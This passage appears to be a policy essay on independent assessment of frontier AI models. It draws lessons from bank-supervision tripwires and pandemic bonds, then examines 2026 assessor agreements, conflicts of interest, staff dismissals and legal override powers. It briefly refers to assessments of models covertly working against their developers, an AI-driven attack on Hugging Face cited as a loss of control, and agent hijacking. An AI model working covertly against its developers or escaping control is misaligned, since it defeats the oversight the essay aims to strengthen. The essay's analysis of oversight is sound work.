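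Supervisors made little use of their power to move a bank down because they first had to give notice and the opportunity for a hearing, which took time. The inspectors general cite guidance that a different kind of order was often faster, especially if the bank agreed to it, and most troubled banks in their samples were under some formal order. Using the power only twice therefore does not show that regulators did nothing. But the other orders could also come late. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28 percent had received no other enforcement action until the last 90 days before failure.

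Bank supervisors faced official inquiries after major failures, which should have made them readier to act, yet many hesitated. Examiners said after the 1980s crisis that it was difficult to persuade managers, or even their own superiors, that a profitable bank could be heading for trouble. An AI assessor might have the same difficulty with a successful company. An outside body may therefore need safeguards against its own reluctance to fire a trigger as well as its bias towards firing one.

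*Bank Supervision*, a 1991 GAO report on an earlier group of 72 banks, found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases. It proposed a "tripwire" system, whose earliest tripwires would respond to unsafe practices before capital fell. Regulators objected that they could not put numbers on things like management quality and needed to judge each case. The 1991 law called for numerical standards on loan quality and earnings, but Congress removed that requirement in 1994 after complaints about the burden on banks. When the crisis came, capital was the only firm trigger. In 2011, GAO proposed adding more triggers, such as one for loan quality.

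The strictest part of the law worked better. Of 117 banks that had almost run out of capital, regulators closed 105 within the 90-day deadline and the other 12 within 129 days. The deadline could be extended only if the bank's regulator and the FDIC, which insures deposits, agreed and wrote down their reasons. After 270 days, the bank had to close unless both certified that it was viable. State officials under pressure to give a bank more time found the clear deadline useful. Holds on AI models could work similarly, with more people having to agree and give more justification each time someone wants to postpone the decision. One difference is that extra time kept a troubled bank open, while extending a hold would keep an AI model off the market.

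An AI regulator would have a harder job than a bank regulator. There were about 8,500 insured banks, and a failure became public within months, so GAO could estimate how well different signals predicted it. AI companies release a few leading models a year, and a dangerous ability may never become known if nobody uses it. Capital also has a common unit, even when a bank reports it badly, but the same score on two cyber tests can mean quite different things. GAO's figures therefore support combining early signals, but they don't show how much weight to give a particular AI evaluation.

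### The World Bank's pandemic bonds in 2020

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are an example of a trigger that requires many conditions to be met and that nobody can fire early. The bank sold the bonds to investors in 2017. If an outbreak met the conditions in the contract, the investors would lose some of their money, which would go to poor countries fighting the disease. For a coronavirus, the conditions included a minimum number of deaths, spread to more than one country, continuing growth, and at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began.

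Requiring every condition to be met reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each of four conditions held in 90 percent of real emergencies, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 66 percent. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the World Bank's pandemic bonds, because too few died in any second country. A separate fund at the bank, which officials could release on their own judgement, helped pay for the response.

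The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020. The outbreak did not meet the bonds' conditions until the end of that month, when the virus had already spread to most of the world. The bonds then paid out about $196 million. The trigger worked as written, but an override like the one in banking law would have let officials release the money weeks earlier.

Investors would probably have refused to buy the bonds on those terms or demanded much higher interest, because each false alarm would have cost them money directly. They needed a rule that nobody who wanted the money could influence. An AI company can make a similar complaint about an outside assessor, but it has no contract with the public that sets a price for the risk, and the people exposed to a dangerous model have not been paid to accept a late trigger. COVID-19 was visible to everyone long before the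 bonds paid out, whereas the first signs of a dangerous AI capability may be in records that only the company can read.

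## Whether assessors have the independence, access and power to act

An outside assessor who is supposed to activate a capability trigger needs to see the company's evidence and be able to reach an unwelcome conclusion without losing income or future access. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside assessors in autumn 2026 show how much access and independence the companies will accept. Somebody must also have a duty to act on the assessor's findings, and that duty would have to come from a company's own framework or from the law.

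### The terms of the autumn 2026 agreements

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public summary. An assessor in that position can't promise to tell the public about a threshold the company has missed.

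Both companies at first sought significant control over what embedded assessors could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, and settled on three tiers of access. First-tier assessors investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier assessors receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and so far only METR has it.

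OpenAI instead negotiated a separate arrangement with each of its four assessors.

| Agreement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Weapons chapter of the August risk report | First tier | Needs Anthropic's approval |
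| Anthropic and Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact the evidence |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; quality of monitoring | Versions of the model saved during the run, plus training and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
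| OpenAI and Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR has the most freedom to choose its own questions at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, it sets its own priorities and designs experiments, but only within one reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes this run as its largest so far. METR may find failures that OpenAI's tests overlooked, but it would need a new agreement to investigate them in another model. It has broader access at Anthropic, which should make unexpected findings easier to pursue.

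Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rules on evidence. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find proof in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that, if OpenAI refuses, it can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, though readers still wouldn't learn the missing information.

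OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will see the full reports and can talk to the assessors directly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). People with authority over the company can therefore see the evidence even if it is not published. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the announced terms do not commit it to act on the reports. Anthropic's agreements do not require it to act on findings either.

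These agreements are also poorly matched to the thresholds. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and none is meant to determine whether a model has reached High or Critical in cyber or biology. Transluce will come closest in 2027, when it plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide that a model is ready for release. At Anthropic, SecureBio reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where missing a threshold could have very serious consequences. It has the weakest publication rights of the three tiers, though Anthropic has said it will consider expanding them after the review.

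### OpenAI's terms and Altman's promise

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

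Apollo may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This is a serious restriction, because an employee who knows of a missed danger may not be approved and may not want the company to learn who raised it. Von Arx said interviews help assessors find their own blind spots. An internal chat archive could also do this, by showing that staff doubted a test before its results became an official finding.

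Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. The magazine is not a neutral critic, since its parent company is suing OpenAI, but much of its case rests on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

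OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims.

Part of this defence is sound. Code, training data and intermediate versions of a model are probably more useful to Apollo for testing the four claims than a general right of access to the company. The agreements also clearly improve on the terms METR had in June. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised, particularly when Anthropic had announced something closer to that promise a month earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and hopes they will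 lead to the original commitment, but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention it.

Companies have a security reason to limit assessors' access. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because its evaluators may also work for other developers. Clubic reports, however, that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the need is great enough. METR's team at Anthropic is also closed off from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and, in a later incident, probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation with employee-level access to several AI companies would be a more attractive target.

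Time can limit an assessor as much as access does. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They had two days there at first, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out important details. If these investigators had held an override, they would have had to decide whether six days of work and an analysis done partly by AI agents gave them enough evidence to halt a model.

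### Who pays the assessors

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and is funded by donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not depend on any AI company to pay its staff. But METR's *Featured Research* discloses that it accepts free access and tokens, which are credits for using a company's models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

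The access matters more than the money it saves. METR could buy tokens for public models from its own funds, but it can get an unreleased model only from its developer. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore damage its work by withholding access, even if it had never paid METR. METR recognised this weakness early. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes it as saying that companies had given it informal access and computing credits, but had made no formal access commitments, which it thought evaluators should have. METR now has signed agreements, though each company decides whether to renew its own.

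Apollo and Goodfire are paid for their work at OpenAI, according to Infobae, while METR and Transluce are unpaid but may accept credits. The problem is that OpenAI chooses the assessor, negotiates the scope and decides whether to hire it again. The fee itself does not make an assessment worthless, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. Someone else could choose the assessor while the company still paid, for instance through a levy on all large developers.

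Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to fix problems, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good independently. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that might be sold to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire would therefore be a poor choice to hold an override over OpenAI, even if its technical work were excellent.

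Anthropic's rule against evaluators who depend on it financially also covers operational dependence. METR clearly meets the financial requirement, but whether it meets the operational one depends on how easily it could work without Anthropic's models, which it used to analyse much of the data in its acceleration assessment. If assessors suspect a company's models of covert misbehaviour, they should at least check important results with another developer's model.

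### A small field

People often move between AI companies and the bodies that assess them. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an AI auditing institute, in January 2026 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Karnofsky worked with METR on the first safety frameworks and later rewrote Anthropic's. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research and then joined OpenAI. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI.

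Staff movement between AI companies and assessors is useful, because an assessor who has trained large models knows where to look and what excuses to expect. It can also make assessors reluctant to accuse former colleagues or a company they may want to join. A one- or two-year ban on taking a job with an assessed company would make assessors less reluctant to accuse a possible future employer. It would also shrink the supply of qualified people, who can already earn far more inside the companies.

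The field is also so small that it is difficult to find two assessors whose errors are independent. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office, partners with the UK institute and belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety. If METR's methods miss something, a government that relies on them may miss it too. A second assessor from the same few organisations would add less protection than one whose errors were independent.

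Secret tests can stop a company from preparing its model for the questions. MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, withholds some of the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark so that it can rotate them. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind researchers writing about a privately administered version, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Even when the prompts are secret, the assessor still needs to know that it has received the right model, with the right tools and enough time to get the most out of it.

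### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators and other organisations, and OpenAI denied the connection.

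In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal rules during it. They said Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and said he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. According to the letter, Wang opened a sensitive email by accident because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and she reported it within minutes.

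All three denied leaking a story about new model designs to the press. In their letter they are defending their own conduct, and OpenAI may have evidence that they did not address, so the case does not prove that the company punishes cooperation with assessors.

The dismissals can discourage cooperation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who doesn't know why a colleague lost his job after working closely with METR may decide it is safer to say little to the next assessor. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations and to keep Altman's promise. They feared that their dismissal would become a pretext for giving assessors less access. When the November terms appeared, Korbak wrote that the promise had been "just an awkward overpromise". OpenAI's list of approved contacts makes the rules clearer, but it does so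 by limiting whom the assessors can hear from.

### What the law allows

Voluntary agreements could matter less if a public authority had the power to declare that a model had reached a threshold, or to stop the model. Most existing instruments provide neither power.

| Instrument | Date | Can an outsider declare a threshold reached? | Can an outsider stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models from August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | Yes, but only the Act's own threshold | Yes |
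| EU Code of Practice | Published July 10, 2025; voluntary | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 1, 2026 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | No |
| White House Accord | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary | No | No |

The EU AI Act comes closest to an outside override. It presumes that any model above a threshold of 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can force the Commission to consider a model, but only the Commission can designate it.

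This threshold is much lower than those in company frameworks. Leading models routinely exceed 10^25 operations, so the designation does not separate models that could help build a weapon from those that could not. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, but the designation would not oblige OpenAI to treat a model as Critical under its own framework.

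The Commission's other powers matter more for that purpose. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or its source code. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An organisation such as METR could therefore, in principle, test a model on the Commission's behalf, and its findings could lead to a binding order.

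The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so its authority over models that a company uses only internally is doubtful. The research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was one of these. Recall is also possible only after a model's release, when people may already have misused it.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers more of the period before release. Signatories define tiers of risk and agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find any. Their frameworks must describe whether and how outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to proceed. A company could use that clause to let an assessor override its decision,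 but it can equally state that outsiders have no such influence.

California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it assesses its thresholds and uses third parties, but the developer chooses the thresholds and decides when a model has reached them. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An outsider's report could provide evidence that a developer had broken its own rules or misled the public about a catastrophic risk, but the penalty would come afterwards and would not hold the model back.

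SB 53 also protects certain safety employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. That list does not include private assessors such as METR. An employee who tells an embedded assessor about a missed threshold therefore has weaker protection under this law than one who tells the attorney general, though the assessor may be far better able to understand the evidence.

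California has considered stronger measures. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 provided for private bodies, designated by the attorney general, to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits. Withdrawing a certificate would end that protection but would not stop the model. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state. That could help with the conflicts of interest among assessors, but it would not give anyone authority over a threshold.

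New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened. The bill that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to is much closer to SB 53, with published frameworks, incident reports, fines and a new state office to oversee developers. The office will know more than the public, but the developer will still decide whether a model is too risky.

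The six companies covered by the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Since the Accord has no legal force, a company that ignored its auditor would face political and commercial pressure but no penalty under the Accord.

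### Government power and voluntary access

The EU's powers show that a legal override is possible, but many people would be uneasy about giving one to a government. Officials could fire a trigger to punish a company they disliked, or decline to fire it for one they favoured, and companies can't prepare for a rule that depends on officials' preferences at the time. American policy in 2026 gives some basis for these worries. The White House told OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 in June without defining what would make it safe, yet the Trump administration has also encouraged companies to police themselves, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes.

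Letting officials fire a trigger but not block one would help with only part of this, because they could still halt one developer and leave its rival alone. To prevent that, the law would have to apply the same published thresholds to every large developer, require written reasons from officials and give companies a quick appeal. An agency partly independent of elected politicians would also help, though it would still depend on them for its budget and leaders.

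Governments can also be slow. The EU gave its Commission the power to enforce duties on general-purpose models a year after those duties began. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November agreements, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit that late can punish a company and change its later behaviour, but several new models may have come out by then. Private assessors have not been much faster. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report took months to appear, even though the company cooperated.

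Technical skill is less of an obstacle for government assessors than critics sometimes suggest. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Its team first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI had early access only because OpenAI voluntarily granted it.

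That dependence is the main argument for legal power. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case from April in which OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, and that outside testing it had organised confirmed this. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word. The fix may have worked, but an assessor that can't examine the version a company releases can't tell whether a trigger should fire.

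A company can also reduce voluntary access without formally withdrawing it, by agreeing to a narrower scope next time, taking longer to answer questions, or letting a four-month project end. These changes are hardest to resist when an assessor is about to find something damaging, because the company gains most from them then. Publicity offers some protection, as the reaction to OpenAI's terms showed, but it didn't produce the access Altman had promised.

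A government could fix this without taking over the technical work. It could give approved assessors a legal right to test unreleased models and interview staff in private, and protect employees who talk to them. The assessors would report to an agency with the power to impose a short hold. They would not have to fear losing access over an unwelcome finding, and an official who ignored such a finding would have to give reasons in writing. Political interference could still affect the agency's decision, but people who could object would already have the evidence.
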